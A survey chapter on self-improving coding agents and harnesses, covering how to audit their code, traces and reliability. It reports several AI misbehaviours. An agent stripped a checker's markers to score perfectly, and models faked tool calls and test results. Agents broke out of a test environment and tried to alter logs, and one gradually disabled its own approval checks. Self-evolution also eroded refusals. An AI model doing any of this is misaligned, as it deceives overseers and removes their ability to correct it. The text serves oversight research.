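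Liu and colleagues gave HGM and their own system the same starting agent, the same open-weight Qwen model and 200 task evaluations each. On a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, HGM raised the agent's score from 68.3% to 73.3% and the new system raised it to 78.3%, a difference of only three tasks. The gap was much larger on Polyglot, where HGM raised the score from 50.8% to 77.9% and the new system raised it to 93.2%. The new system's Polyglot score fell to 79.7% without the comparison between two tasks and to 74.6% without the comparison between two agents. These runs are expensive, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they made too few to know how much the results vary.

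Transfer between benchmarks was less certain than it had looked in 2025. When Liu and colleagues tested the agents evolved on Polyglot on a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, HGM's agent scored 13.3%, below the starting agent's 16.7%. The new system's agent scored 26.7%.

### Meta-Harness

Meta-Harness, which appeared in March 2026, belongs with ADAS because the agent that writes the harness is separate from the one that uses it. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, define the objective as

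*H*\* = arg max over *H* of E[*r*(*τ*, *x*)].

Here *x* is a task, *τ* is the record of a run on that task by a fixed model in harness *H*, and *r* is the score for that run. The formula defines the best harness as the one with the highest average score over the tasks. The best harness can change with the model or the choice of tasks.

The loop is simpler than the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The program first tests a few existing harnesses and saves the code, scores and traces of each in a folder. A coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, searches the folder for causes of failure using ordinary command-line tools, then writes new harnesses. It can start from any earlier harness. The program checks that each new harness runs, tests it and adds the results to the folder. A typical run tests about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds and takes a few hours.

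Full traces can fill millions of tokens, and many earlier methods gave the model only scores or short summaries. Lee and colleagues measured the difference on text classification, where the model assigns labels such as diseases or criminal charges to short descriptions:

| What the proposing agent could read | Median accuracy of its harnesses | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
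| Code, scores and summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Code, scores and full traces | 50.0% | 56.7% |

With full traces, even the median harness beat the best one from either other condition. Summaries added almost nothing, presumably because they omitted the details that explain a failure. The experiment covers only this kind of task, and these scores come from the examples used in the search. On new examples, the selected harness scored 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for the best earlier harness. Most of that gain came from the legal dataset, and the new harness did slightly worse on one of the other two.

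In a second test, Meta-Harness wrote code that finds solved examples to help a model with difficult mathematics problems. The code raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models. Lee and colleagues call all five "held-out", but Meta-Harness had used one of them while searching for the code. A standard keyword search raised accuracy by 3.4 points.

The third test used TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 long command-line tasks. With Opus 4.6, the new harness completed 76.4% of the tasks, compared with 74.7% for the hand-written harness it was based on. The search had used the same 89 tasks, so this small lead may not carry over to other tasks. Lee and colleagues checked the code for answers copied from particular tasks, but a harness can fit a benchmark too closely even without copied answers.

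The log of the TerminalBench-2 search shows how the agent used the traces. Its first two harnesses each combined a bug fix with a new prompt about cleaning up files, and both scored about six points below the starting harness. In its notes, the agent attributed the drop to the prompt. Its third harness kept the fixes but restored the old prompt, which recovered nearly all of the lost points. After three more failures, the agent left the loop unchanged and added a single command that runs before the first model call, which produced the best harness of the run. The command lists the available files, programming languages and installation tools, which saves the model a few turns of exploration.

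### New abilities or more reliable ones

A better score can mean that an agent solves new tasks, or that it more often solves tasks it could already solve occasionally. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, call the first expansion and the second elicitation. They separate the two by running every task many times and calculating pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If *c* out of *n* recorded attempts succeeded, then for one task

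pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. If an agent fixes the discount bug in two of ten attempts, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. A harness that raised its success to eight attempts in ten would quadruple pass@1, but pass@5 could rise only from 78% to 100%.

Kim and colleagues used Meta-Harness, this time with Opus 5 writing the harnesses. The clearest example of elicitation was on LawBench, where a model predicts criminal charges from descriptions of 100 cases. The new harness raised a small model's pass@1 by 25 points, which put it 16 points above a model six times its size in a basic harness. But after 64 attempts at each case, the small model had solved 56 cases with the new harness and 53 with the old one, while the larger model had solved 60. With the new harness, the small model solved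 seven cases it hadn't solved with the old one, but failed to solve four that it had.

Expansion was more common when the agent could gather information. One question in HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several documents, asks about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The basic harness used the question itself as the query for both searches and failed to find the relevant page in all 128 attempts. The improved harness took the producer's name from the first search's results and searched for that. It reached the page in 125 attempts and answered correctly in 122, so the model could already answer the question when given the page.

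The new harnesses brought little improvement on the hardest HotpotQA questions. They solved between 70.7% and 73.2% of them at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 70.7% for the original harness and 78.0% for a larger model. A further search focused on hard questions made success more frequent but didn't increase the number of questions solved. On the hard tasks in AppWorld, the set of simulated apps, the share solved at least once rose from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%. The best of these results only matched the same model with more reasoning effort.

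Elicitation is still valuable to someone who needs one good answer. A lawyer, for example, can't easily use 64 predictions if only one is right and nothing shows which. Expansion matters more to a system that learns from its own successes, because it can't learn from a task until it has succeeded at it at least once. The evidence so far comes from a few benchmarks and a handful of searches.

Kim and colleagues also found a failure that a reader could trace to a few lines of code. One harness chose its prompt based on the number and length of the possible labels. If a dataset had many short labels, the harness used a prompt that allowed several answers, which suited cases with more than one criminal charge. It used the same rule for Banking77, a set of customer questions with exactly one correct label each, and some answers contained two labels.

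### When an agent improves the score instead of the task

Zhang and colleagues report a more serious failure in Appendix H of their paper. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and result, such as a list of passing tests that nobody had run. The researchers asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce this behaviour. To measure it, they had the harness add special markers to its record of each real tool call. If those markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model had imitated a call.

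One descendant got a perfect score after only two changes without solving the problem. It had removed the markers, against its instructions, so the checker could no longer detect an imitation. A comment in the changed code describes the edit as a switch to a structured format. We can't tell from the code alone whether the model was trying to defeat the checker or tidy up the log, but the effect on the score would be the same. Another descendant solved much of the real problem and scored 1.67 out of 2, so a program that kept the highest-scoring agent would have chosen the wrong one.

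Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agents during self-modification. They write that this kind of failure, which they call objective hacking, happened more often when the functions were visible, though they give no rates. Hiding the functions wasn't enough because they relied on markers produced by code the agent could edit. The web shop has the same weakness if an agent can rewrite the program that reports whether the discount test passed.

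### Side effects of learning from experience

An agent can also become less safe without exploiting a checker. Shao and colleagues call such unintended changes "misevolution". In one of their tests, SE-Agent worked on SWE-bench tasks for three rounds and saved strategies from them. Its refusal rate on requests for harmful code was 99.4% without these strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

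This is a large change for text about ordinary programming to produce, but the result covers only one model, Qwen3-Coder-480B. The test also compared saved strategies with no memory at all, so the change could come from having a long coding text in the prompt rather than from the strategies' content. Telling the model to treat memories as references, not rules, raised refusals to only 66.9%.

A single saved experience can change how an agent behaves later. A simulated customer-service agent behaved stably for about 50 conversations, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, which the harness saved. By the 60th conversation, the agent was offering refunds far too readily. In the web shop, the harness code would be unchanged, but a developer could find the cause by reading the saved ratings.

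Saved tools also carried risks. Shao and colleagues tested eight models on 25 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent could build a tool for a harmless task and then faced a similar task that called for more care. For example, a tool that unpacks archives might later receive one designed to write files outside the intended folder. The paper's introduction says that agents created and reused potentially vulnerable tools in over 76% of cases, but the detailed results give an average of 65.5%, with 76% for the worst model, GPT-4o. These figures include cases where the agent used a sound tool carelessly.

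Automatic workflow design had a similar side effect. As a system called AFlow improved a coding workflow over 20 rounds, the workflow's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow produced three answers and selected one. The selection step tended to pick detailed answers, and for harmful requests the most detailed answer could also be the most harmful.

In February 2026, Liu and colleagues repeated the tool test on 11 newer models. Unsafe outcomes ranged from 24% for GPT-5.2 to 56% for Gemini 3 Pro and averaged about 43%, so the problem had persisted, perhaps at a lower rate. This isn't an independent replication, because it comes from the same Shanghai laboratory and some of the same people. A written safety reminder reduced Gemini 3 Pro's rate to 16% and left Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 40%. With the reminder, Kimi K2's rate rose from 40% to 52%, a difference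 of only three cases out of 25.

The models also received prepared memories in which questionable shortcuts had earned good ratings. In the customer-service cases, the share of GPT-5.2's answers that were unsafe rose from 0% to 100%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any of the four areas tested. The memories were written for the test, so the results don't show how often an agent would collect such memories by itself.

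Experience can also make an agent safer. After 48 hours on Moltbook, one OpenClaw agent had rewritten its core instructions. Liu and colleagues tested four models with the new instructions on 30 web pages containing hidden commands. Each model obeyed the commands on one to six fewer pages than with the original instructions, probably because Moltbook contained an unusual number of posts about security at the time. Agents that started with strict safety instructions were much less likely to rewrite them.

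### Safeguards used so far

Most of these experiments ran in sandboxes. Zhang and colleagues also put a time limit on every run, and Liu and colleagues ran the Mendel Gödel Machine in containers with no network access, where the host computer's files were read-only. Such limits contain the damage from a bad change, but they don't make the scores reliable, since the agent that removed the markers did so inside a sandbox.

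Hidden tests address that problem more directly. In the Mendel Gödel Machine, the agents had no access to private tests or their results while they evolved. Meta-Harness kept separate test sets for classification and mathematics, though not for TerminalBench-2. A hidden test works best if the agent can't edit the code that produces the evidence, including logs. The Darwin Gödel Machine protected part of its process by keeping the archive and the choice of parents outside the agents' control.

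SICA gave its agents more freedom. A second model checks the running agent every 30 seconds by default and can send it a warning or stop it. But Robeyns and colleagues let the agents modify this overseer along with the rest of the harness, so a later version could weaken it. A web interface shows the whole run, but it helps only if someone is watching.

Benchmarks can also miss safety problems. A search that scores agents only on coding ability wouldn't detect the fall in refusals that Shao and colleagues found, and might select an agent whose refusals had fallen. Robeyns and colleagues suggest adding safety tests to the benchmarks run on every new version. Shao and colleagues propose scanning new tools for vulnerabilities before saving them and having a second model check them before reuse, but they didn't test this proposal.

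When a bad change gets through, developers can use records of each version's ancestry to find where it began. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive links every agent it keeps to its parent and to the exact lines that changed, so developers can trace the missing markers to a single edit. They can then roll back to an earlier version. An agent like OpenClaw is harder to restore because developers must also find every note, log and skill it changed. Rolling back the code can't recover a refund the agent has already paid.

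## What reading an agent's code can and cannot tell you

A record of every change to an agent, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, helps only if someone can read the changed lines and work out their effect. With some lines this takes a minute. With others, nobody can do it without running the model. This short harness for the web shop contains both kinds:

```
TOOLS = {"read_file": read_file,
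         "edit_file": edit_file,
         "run_test": run_test}

def run(task):
    history = [INSTRUCTIONS, task]
    for step in range(20):
        reply = model(history)
        history.append(reply)
        call = parse(reply)
        if call is None:
            return reply
        if call.name in TOOLS:
            result = TOOLS[call.name](**call.args)
        else:
            result = "There is no such tool."
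        history.append(result)
    return "Stopped after 20 steps."
```

### What a reader can prove

The loop runs at most 20 times and calls the model once each time, so a run makes at most 20 model calls whatever the model returns, provided none of the three tools makes model calls of its own. A run could still go on forever, because a test that never finishes would block the loop, so `run_test` needs its own time limit.

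The reader can also prove that the harness will never call a tool outside the list. If the model requests `send_email`, it gets an error message. But this doesn't prove that the agent can't send email at all, which is probably what the shop's owner wants to know. The model can use `edit_file` to write a test containing any code, and `run_test` will execute it, so the two tools together act as a code interpreter even though neither is listed as one. To rule out email, the reader has to check what the sandbox around `run_test` allows.

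Such a proof can't establish which file the model will edit. The path comes from the model's reply, which depends on the weights and everything in the history, including customer complaints that may not have been written yet. A developer can narrow the range by making `edit_file` reject every path outside the pricing folder. A reader then knows that this tool won't change the shopping cart code, but not whether it will change `price.py` or another file in the pricing folder.

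The four places where behaviour is written therefore offer different evidence at each stage:

| | Before the run | During the run | After the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Results of earlier tests | Outputs, and written reasoning if the provider shows it | How often the model repeats an output when someone resends the prompt |
| Instructions | The exact wording | Whether the wording is still in the prompt | Whether the recorded actions complied |
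| Harness code | Limits that hold for every output | Which branch the program took | Why the program allowed or rejected an action |
| Generated code | Only the limits of the sandbox | The full program, if the harness pauses before executing it | The program and its output, if the trace includes them |

### Reviewing and comparing code

Source review means reading an agent's code instead of its documentation. It can uncover details that would otherwise go unnoticed, such as the Agentless editing tool that always reports success. Rombaut argues that it also explains patterns that can't be explained from traces alone. One study he cites found that failed runs were 12% to 82% longer than successful ones. Short runs could come from a harness that stops early, searches efficiently or has a low step limit, and only the code shows which.

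A version diff lists the lines that differ between two versions of a program. If `range(20)` becomes `range(200)`, a reviewer can see that a run may now make ten times as many model calls. If the instruction "fix the bug" becomes "fix the bug and anything related to it", the diff is just as short, but someone has to test the agent to learn the effect. Other changes don't appear in the diff of an agent's own files. Google's ADK 2.0 began to ignore some developers' logging code even though their files hadn't changed. A provider can also update a hosted model without changing its name. So a useful comparison also needs the exact versions of the libraries and the model.

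A static analyser, which is a program that examines code without running it, can automate part of the reading. For a harness, it can treat the model's reply as text that might be anything and work out which functions that text could reach. It could then warn that `reply` leads to code execution through `run_test`, a path that a hurried reviewer might miss. But the harness looks up each tool by name while it runs, so the analyser needs the contents of `TOOLS`. If an MCP server supplies that list when the agent starts, it isn't in the developer's files.

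### Traces and replay

Once the agent has run, its trace contains the decisions that nobody could have read in the code beforehand. If each framework records these decisions in its own way, an investigator needs separate software for each framework. OpenTelemetry, an open standard that many companies use to monitor web services, provides a common format. It represents a run as a tree of "spans". Each span covers one operation and records when it started and ended, which operation triggered it, and a set of named attributes. Its conventions for generative AI standardize the names of attributes such as the model, the tool and the number of tokens. The bug-fixing agent would produce one span for the whole run and, beneath it, one for each model call and each tool call.

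A trace in a shared format can still be incomplete. Prompts often contain personal data, so an operator may keep the timings and token counts but not the text. That trace would show that the agent edited a file at step 7, but not what the model had read by then.

Developers can also rerun a trace. One way is to feed the recorded replies back through the harness without calling the model, which tests the code. After adding a rule to `edit_file`, for example, a developer could find out which of last month's edits it would have rejected. The replay is reliable only up to the first rejection, because the model would then have received a different result and might have done something else.

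The second method is to send a recorded prompt to the model repeatedly. Suppose the agent edited the test at step 7. If the model does the same in 40 of 50 repeats, the edit was not a chance result. If the investigator then deletes one sentence from the customer's complaint and the model edits the test in only 5 of 50 repeats, that sentence had a large effect. This is stronger evidence than any explanation the model gives, but it requires the complete prompt, the original settings and a model that the provider still offers.

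*Plans Fade Fast* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind. An agent writes a step-by-step plan early in a task, and the plan stays in its history. The researchers then replay the same actions and results without the plan to measure how much it still matters at each later step. The agent's later messages may repeat parts of the plan, so removing the plan may not remove all of its content from the history. The paper acknowledges that separating the effect of the plan's content from the effect of having extra text would take further controls, such as filler of the same length.

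All of this assumes the trace is accurate. Gertler and colleagues describe an independent investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment. The agents had shared techniques for faking tool calls, so that the recorded command differed from the one that ran. About 7% of the transcripts examined contained such fakes, all of them small. The investigators also found attempts to alter earlier entries but could not establish that any had succeeded. A trace is therefore better evidence when it is written by a program the agent cannot access.

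### The argument that readable agents are safer

In 2023, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that this kind of agent makes it much less likely that people will lose control of a highly capable AI system. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town where each character is an agent with a file of plain sentences recording what it has observed, what it has concluded and what it plans to do. The program selects relevant sentences and sends them to the model, which writes the next day's plan. One character, Sam Moore, planned to run in a local election, and anyone who opened his file could read that plan.

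Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare such agents with systems that learn a task from a numerical reward. In one experiment, researchers wanted a system to stack a red brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to turn the red brick over. In another, a system that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys it didn't need. A language agent can instead receive the instruction "put the red brick on top of the blue one", or an explanation of what keys are for. Its goals and plans are stored in files that a person or a weaker AI system can check for signs of danger.

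They illustrate the benefit with an estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who multiplied four probabilities, each assuming that the earlier ones hold. These are that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones, that some systems will seek power, that they will permanently disempower humanity, and that this would be an existential catastrophe:

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 10%.

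Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would reduce the first and third "very substantially" and the second "moderately". Dividing the first and third by ten and the second by two gives 0.05%. Cutting the first and third by half and the second by a quarter gives 1.9%, nearly 40 times as much, so the result depends mostly on what they meant by "very substantially".

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a related argument the same year. A developer can make an AI system more capable by training a larger model end to end, or by placing a weaker model in a harness that divides the work into steps people understand. Christiano considered the harness safer at any given level of capability, because people can judge each step and intervene between steps, and because a weaker model is less likely to deceive its developers. He also thought neglecting agents would be risky, because a small later investment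 could then make AI systems suddenly much more capable.

Critics replied that developers would get better results by training models directly on long, complicated tasks, which would move the planning into the weights. Christiano expected such training to make little difference to performance. For coding agents, the critics now seem closer to right. The loop of mini-swe-agent, for example, is easy to read, but most of the agent's skill comes from the model.

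The argument is also only about losing control of AI. Kirk-Giannini said so in a reply to the philosopher Yum, who worried that well-aligned systems would be easier for criminals to misuse.

### Objections

The most basic objection is that the agent's decisions still come from the model's weights. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that nobody can read the network that writes the plans, but they point out that people explain each other's actions by reasons even though nobody can read a person's neurons. They also argue that a model inside an agent can't easily pursue a secret goal. In their account, it has no information that its outputs control anything, and it can carry a plan from one call to the next only by writing it into the agent's memory.

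The first part of that reply no longer fits most agents, whose prompts describe the tools and whose models have been trained on agent work. The second part holds up better, since the weights stay fixed during a run and the next call receives only what the harness stored. But someone has to read it and recognise its significance. Another gap, which a commenter raised on the online version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper, is that the paper doesn't discuss attacks on the underlying model. Christiano had worried about such attacks in earlier work on a similar design, and the defences he proposed were resource-intensive.

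The problem of misplaced rewards also remains when the goal is given in plain language. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine agent that removed the checker's markers was working from a written request.

#### Does the written reasoning explain the action?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. In 2023, researchers found that a hint in the prompt, such as a user's guess at the answer, could change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that an agent's prompts wouldn't contain such hints, and that they couldn't reproduce the effect with GPT-4. But an agent's prompts can include emails, web pages and customer complaints, which often contain other people's opinions. Newer models also omit hints from their reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which reasoning models mentioned the hints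 they had used in only 1% to 20% of cases.

Written reasoning can still have a strong effect on what an agent does. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) used pairs of histories in which a file was either locked or unlocked, and swapped the reasoning between them. Given reasoning from the unlocked version, an agent running the small model Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs. In a further test, the lock changed partway through the history. The agent's choice about moving the file changed in at most two pairs when the history was switched but the reasoning stayed the same. The reasoning clearly steered the action, but the researchers had supplied it, so the result doesn't show that a model's own reasoning mentions everything that influenced it.

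*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) located the weak point more precisely, in the step from reasoning to decision, using a poker simulator in which every decision had a known correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 departed from its stated decision in only 0.7% of cases and DeepSeek-Reasoner in 1.4%. But in about a third of Haiku's interpretable errors, the model restated the rule and estimated the inputs correctly, then reached a decision that contradicted the rule. In those cases, a reader would have needed to see the stated decision to predict the move, because the reasoning pointed to a different one.

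The low error rates depended on the model putting its decision in a labelled field. When a program extracted the decision from ordinary prose, the apparent mismatch rate was 22% to 26%, mostly because the program misread the text. Developers who want to audit decisions should therefore record each one in its own field in the trace.

Even accurate reasoning can be hard to use, because readers can't easily pick out the steps that mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of a reasoning step *a* that follows the text *s* as

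*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*).

Here *V* is the chance that the model will reach its recorded answer from the text so far, and *Q* is the same chance after it adds the step. The researchers estimated both by having the model continue 50 times from each point. In one geometry problem, two steps looked almost identical, with the model suspecting an error and checking again. The first made no difference, but in the second the model found a wrong sign, which raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

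Other models that read the text to find the important steps beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best achievable result. The measure misses some necessary steps, because a step scores zero if the model would have written an equivalent one anyway. The experiments also tested fairly small models on mathematics problems, not agents.

Written reasoning may become less useful as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training.

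#### Ambiguous instructions

Instructions are readable, but people and models can interpret them in different ways. "Change as little as possible" might mean changing the fewest lines or having the smallest effect on customers. Under the first reading, an agent told to make a failing test pass may edit the test, because that can be the shortest change. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that models have enough common sense to handle most cases, and that a developer can state which meaning is right. However, a developer can only clarify ambiguities they have noticed.

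An agent's behavior also depends on habits its model learned in training. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent with four models and eight variations of the plan in its instructions. Without a plan, the agents fell back on workflows from their training, which were often incomplete or inconsistent. The standard plan improved results, and repeating it at intervals reduced violations. Agents did worse with a poor plan than with none, so they were evidently using the text, though not always following it.

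#### Too much code to read

A harness can also grow too large for reviewers to keep up with. Gertler and colleagues mention a product at OpenAI with about a million lines of code, none written by hand. One person reading 500 lines an hour would need 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, to read it all, and the agents would have changed much of it by then.

Reviewers can answer some questions without reading all the code. If every file edit passes through one function, a reviewer can find out which folders the agent can change by checking that function and confirming that nothing bypasses it. This works as long as the agent can't rewrite the function. As an example of "progressive envelope degradation", Gertler and colleagues describe an agent that first changes a test so that it accepts incomplete work, then gives a new tool permission to write files, and finally turns off the approval step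 for that tool. Each diff is small and might pass review, but together they remove most of the control over the agent.

### What outsiders can see

All of these methods require access to the code, which is why Rombaut left out Claude Code and Cursor. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the best survey of what developers publish. It covers 30 widely used agents, with a cutoff of December 31, 2025. Of these, 23 were entirely closed. The other seven, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, had an open-source framework or harness. Ten of the 30 gave users detailed traces of their actions and visible reasoning, and six showed only summarised reasoning.

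Safety information was scarcer. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of it on each of 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. The missing share was highest for business agents, at 66%, and lowest for chat products, at 44%. Only four agents had a system card (a developer's safety report) that covered the agent itself and not just its model. The developers of 25 agents had published no results from internal safety tests.

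These figures cover only what companies publish, and a company may run tests that it never mentions. The researchers gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found plenty of information about what agents could do and little about their safety.

Open code and good documentation don't always go together. Claude Code was the only agent with public information in all eight safety categories, although its core is closed. Alibaba's MobileAgent and n8n have open harnesses, but Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop either of them during a run. An outsider can search their code for a way to do so, but has to trust Anthropic's description of Claude Code or test the product.

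Businesses that build on someone else's platform face a similar problem. HubSpot's customers, for example, create agents by filling in templates. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and its customers can't inspect the model, so neither has a full view of the finished agent.

### A proposed record of the harness

Gertler and colleagues propose a standard description that a developer could publish without releasing the source code. It has 15 mandatory fields. Twelve describe a release: the harness's name and version, the model it runs, each of the eight components, and the parts that may change later. The other three describe a single run: the configuration at the start, every important change during the run, and the configuration and outcome at the end.

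For the bug-fixing agent, the release record would list the 20-step limit, the three tools and the sandbox around `run_test`. The record at the start of a run would add the shop's project instructions. If the agent then gave itself a fourth tool, the change record would show what changed, who requested and authorised the change, how long it was in effect and whether anyone reversed it. The change record would not include every model output or tool call, so an investigator would still need the trace.

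Gertler and colleagues used public documentation to fill in the form for Claude Code 2.0. The release fields were mostly straightforward, such as the default limit of 120 seconds for each shell command. Claude Code doesn't produce any of the three run records, although its logs and diffs can be used to partly reconstruct the changes. Some release entries are too vague to distinguish one harness from another. For example, "Plan-then-execute with an iterative refinement loop" would fit several of the agents Rombaut studied, even though their code differs greatly.

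A harness that writes its own record can also leave things out. An agent that can turn off an approval step might be able to keep that change out of the record. Gertler and colleagues therefore want a separate program to write each entry to storage the agent can't alter, and auditors to check the entries against their own observations of the configuration. Protected storage would preserve the entries, but it wouldn't show that the recorder had captured every change.

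Developers may resist giving a detailed description because it could reveal trade secrets. Gertler and colleagues suggest publishing only hashes (short codes that change if the file changes) of private prompts and code, while letting authorised auditors see the originals. They expect pressure to come mainly from large customers and the people who run benchmark leaderboards, who could refuse agents without a record. The EU's AI Act already requires technical documentation and automatic event logs for high-risk systems, and laws in Colorado, California and South Korea impose other disclosure duties, but none of these laws requires a common record of the harness.

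## Testing agents and measuring their reliability

An ordinary software test runs code on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. This works for most of a harness, because the same input produces the same result every time, but a model's output can vary even when the prompt stays the same. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares this to "flaky" tests in ordinary software, which pass in one run and fail in the next with no change to the code. Developers therefore need to test the harness with fixed model replies, and to run the whole agent many times to see how the model's choices vary.

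### One test of each kind

Suppose the web shop's harness rejects any edit to the test folder. A developer can check this rule without calling a model:

```
def test_rejects_edit_to_tests():
    shop = fresh_copy("web_shop")
    before = read(shop, "tests/test_price.py")
    replies = [call("edit_file", "tests/test_price.py", ""),
               "Done."]
    run(TASK, shop, model=lambda history: replies.pop(0))
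    assert read(shop, "tests/test_price.py") == before
```

In one test, a stand-in for the model, called a mock, requests an edit that would empty the test file, then returns a plain sentence, which ends the run. The test passes only if the file is unchanged. The test runs in a moment, costs nothing and gives the same result every time. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) combines mocks like this with recorded traces, though its evidence for the benefits comes from case studies rather than measurements.

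Whether the agent can fix the discount bug is a different matter, and the developer has to run the real model to find out:

```
def test_fixes_discount_bug():
    passed = 0
    for attempt in range(20):
        shop = fresh_copy("web_shop")
        run(TASK, shop, model=real_model)
        passed += discount_test_passes(shop)
    assert passed >= 18
```

The pass mark of 18 is a compromise between two kinds of error. An agent that still fixes the bug 90% of the time will fail the test in about 32% of runs, and one that has slipped to 80% will pass in about 21%. With 200 attempts and a pass mark of 170, both error rates fall to about 5% or less, but the test costs ten times as much.

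Developers could test the harness much more thoroughly than most do. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined ten popular open-source agents, focusing on the harness code that depends on the model's output, such as the code that parses replies and selects tools. This code made up 22% of the lines on average, and the projects' own tests ran only 44% of it. When the researchers planted small faults in this code, the tests caught 34% of them. This detection rate is more informative than the share of code run, since a test can run a line without checking its result. The rate varied widely between projects, with 71% for Kimi Code and 4% for RD-Agent, a research agent.

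Xiong and colleagues then built a tool that writes tests for this part of a harness. It found 122 bugs in the agents' latest versions, 88 of them previously unknown. On 250 bugs that developers had already fixed, its tests caught only 43, while the best existing tool caught two. A broader survey of 157 open-source agents, *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and Shin, 2026), found that checks focus on basic functions and on restricting high-risk actions.

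### One success, any success, every success

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) separates three questions that a single success rate can blur: how likely an agent is to succeed on one try (pass@1), at least once in *k* tries (pass@*k*), and on all *k* tries (pass^*k*). *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) credits pass^*k* to τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents deal with simulated users.

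If *c* out of *n* recorded attempts at a task succeeded, then

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is again the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. For an agent that fixed the discount bug in eight of ten attempts, pass@1 is 80% and pass@5 is 100%, but pass^5 is only 56/252, or 22%.

Two agents with the same pass@1 can differ greatly on the other measures. Suppose one agent has an independent 90% chance of success on each attempt at any task, while another always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails the rest.

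| | 90% chance on every task | 90% of tasks always, 10% never |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | almost 100% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 43% | 90% |

The 43% figure is 0.9⁸. A developer can improve the first agent by letting it retry, provided there is a way to tell good results from bad ones. Retrying doesn't help the second agent, but its behaviour is predictable, so a developer who knows which tasks it fails can give those tasks to someone else.

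The right measure depends on the job. If a coding agent writes eight patches and a reliable test can pick out one that works, one good patch is enough, so pass@8 is the relevant figure. If an agent handles refunds, each customer gets one try and the shop pays for each mistake, so pass^*k* is closer to what the owner needs to know.

### How consistent current agents are

Few benchmarks run each task often enough to calculate these figures. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models five attempts at each of 100 programming tasks that engineers wrote for the benchmark. The researchers chose the tasks partly for their difficulty. The median task description is 148 words long, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines. In the table, a success means full credit on every criterion.

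| Model | Successful runs | Tasks solved at least once in five | Tasks solved all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (99 tasks) | 3.8% | 9 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.0% | 9 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 1.0% | 5 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.0% | 4 | 0 |

Opus 5.5 solved more tasks at least once than GPT-6 Astra did, but Astra solved more tasks on all five attempts. Of the tasks each model solved at least once, Astra solved 42% on all five attempts and Opus solved 19%. Both models fall between the two imaginary agents above. If Opus had the same 26.6% chance of success on every task, it would solve about 79 tasks at least once and almost none on all five attempts.

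The figures may make some models look better than they are. Vrdoljak and colleagues discarded and repeated any run that hit the limit on steps or output, although a customer would count running out of steps as a failure. This removed 27 runs for Opus 5.5 and 55 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Models are also inconsistent on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tests models on 544 questions that people find simple, in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on one try. A stricter measure, which counts a group only if the model answers all four variants correctly on all four tries, widens the small differences between models. If errors were independent, a model with 98% accuracy would get all 16 answers right 72% of the time, and one with 96% accuracy would do so 52% of the time. The test uses single questions, without tools or a loop, and an agent has many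 more chances to go wrong during a task.

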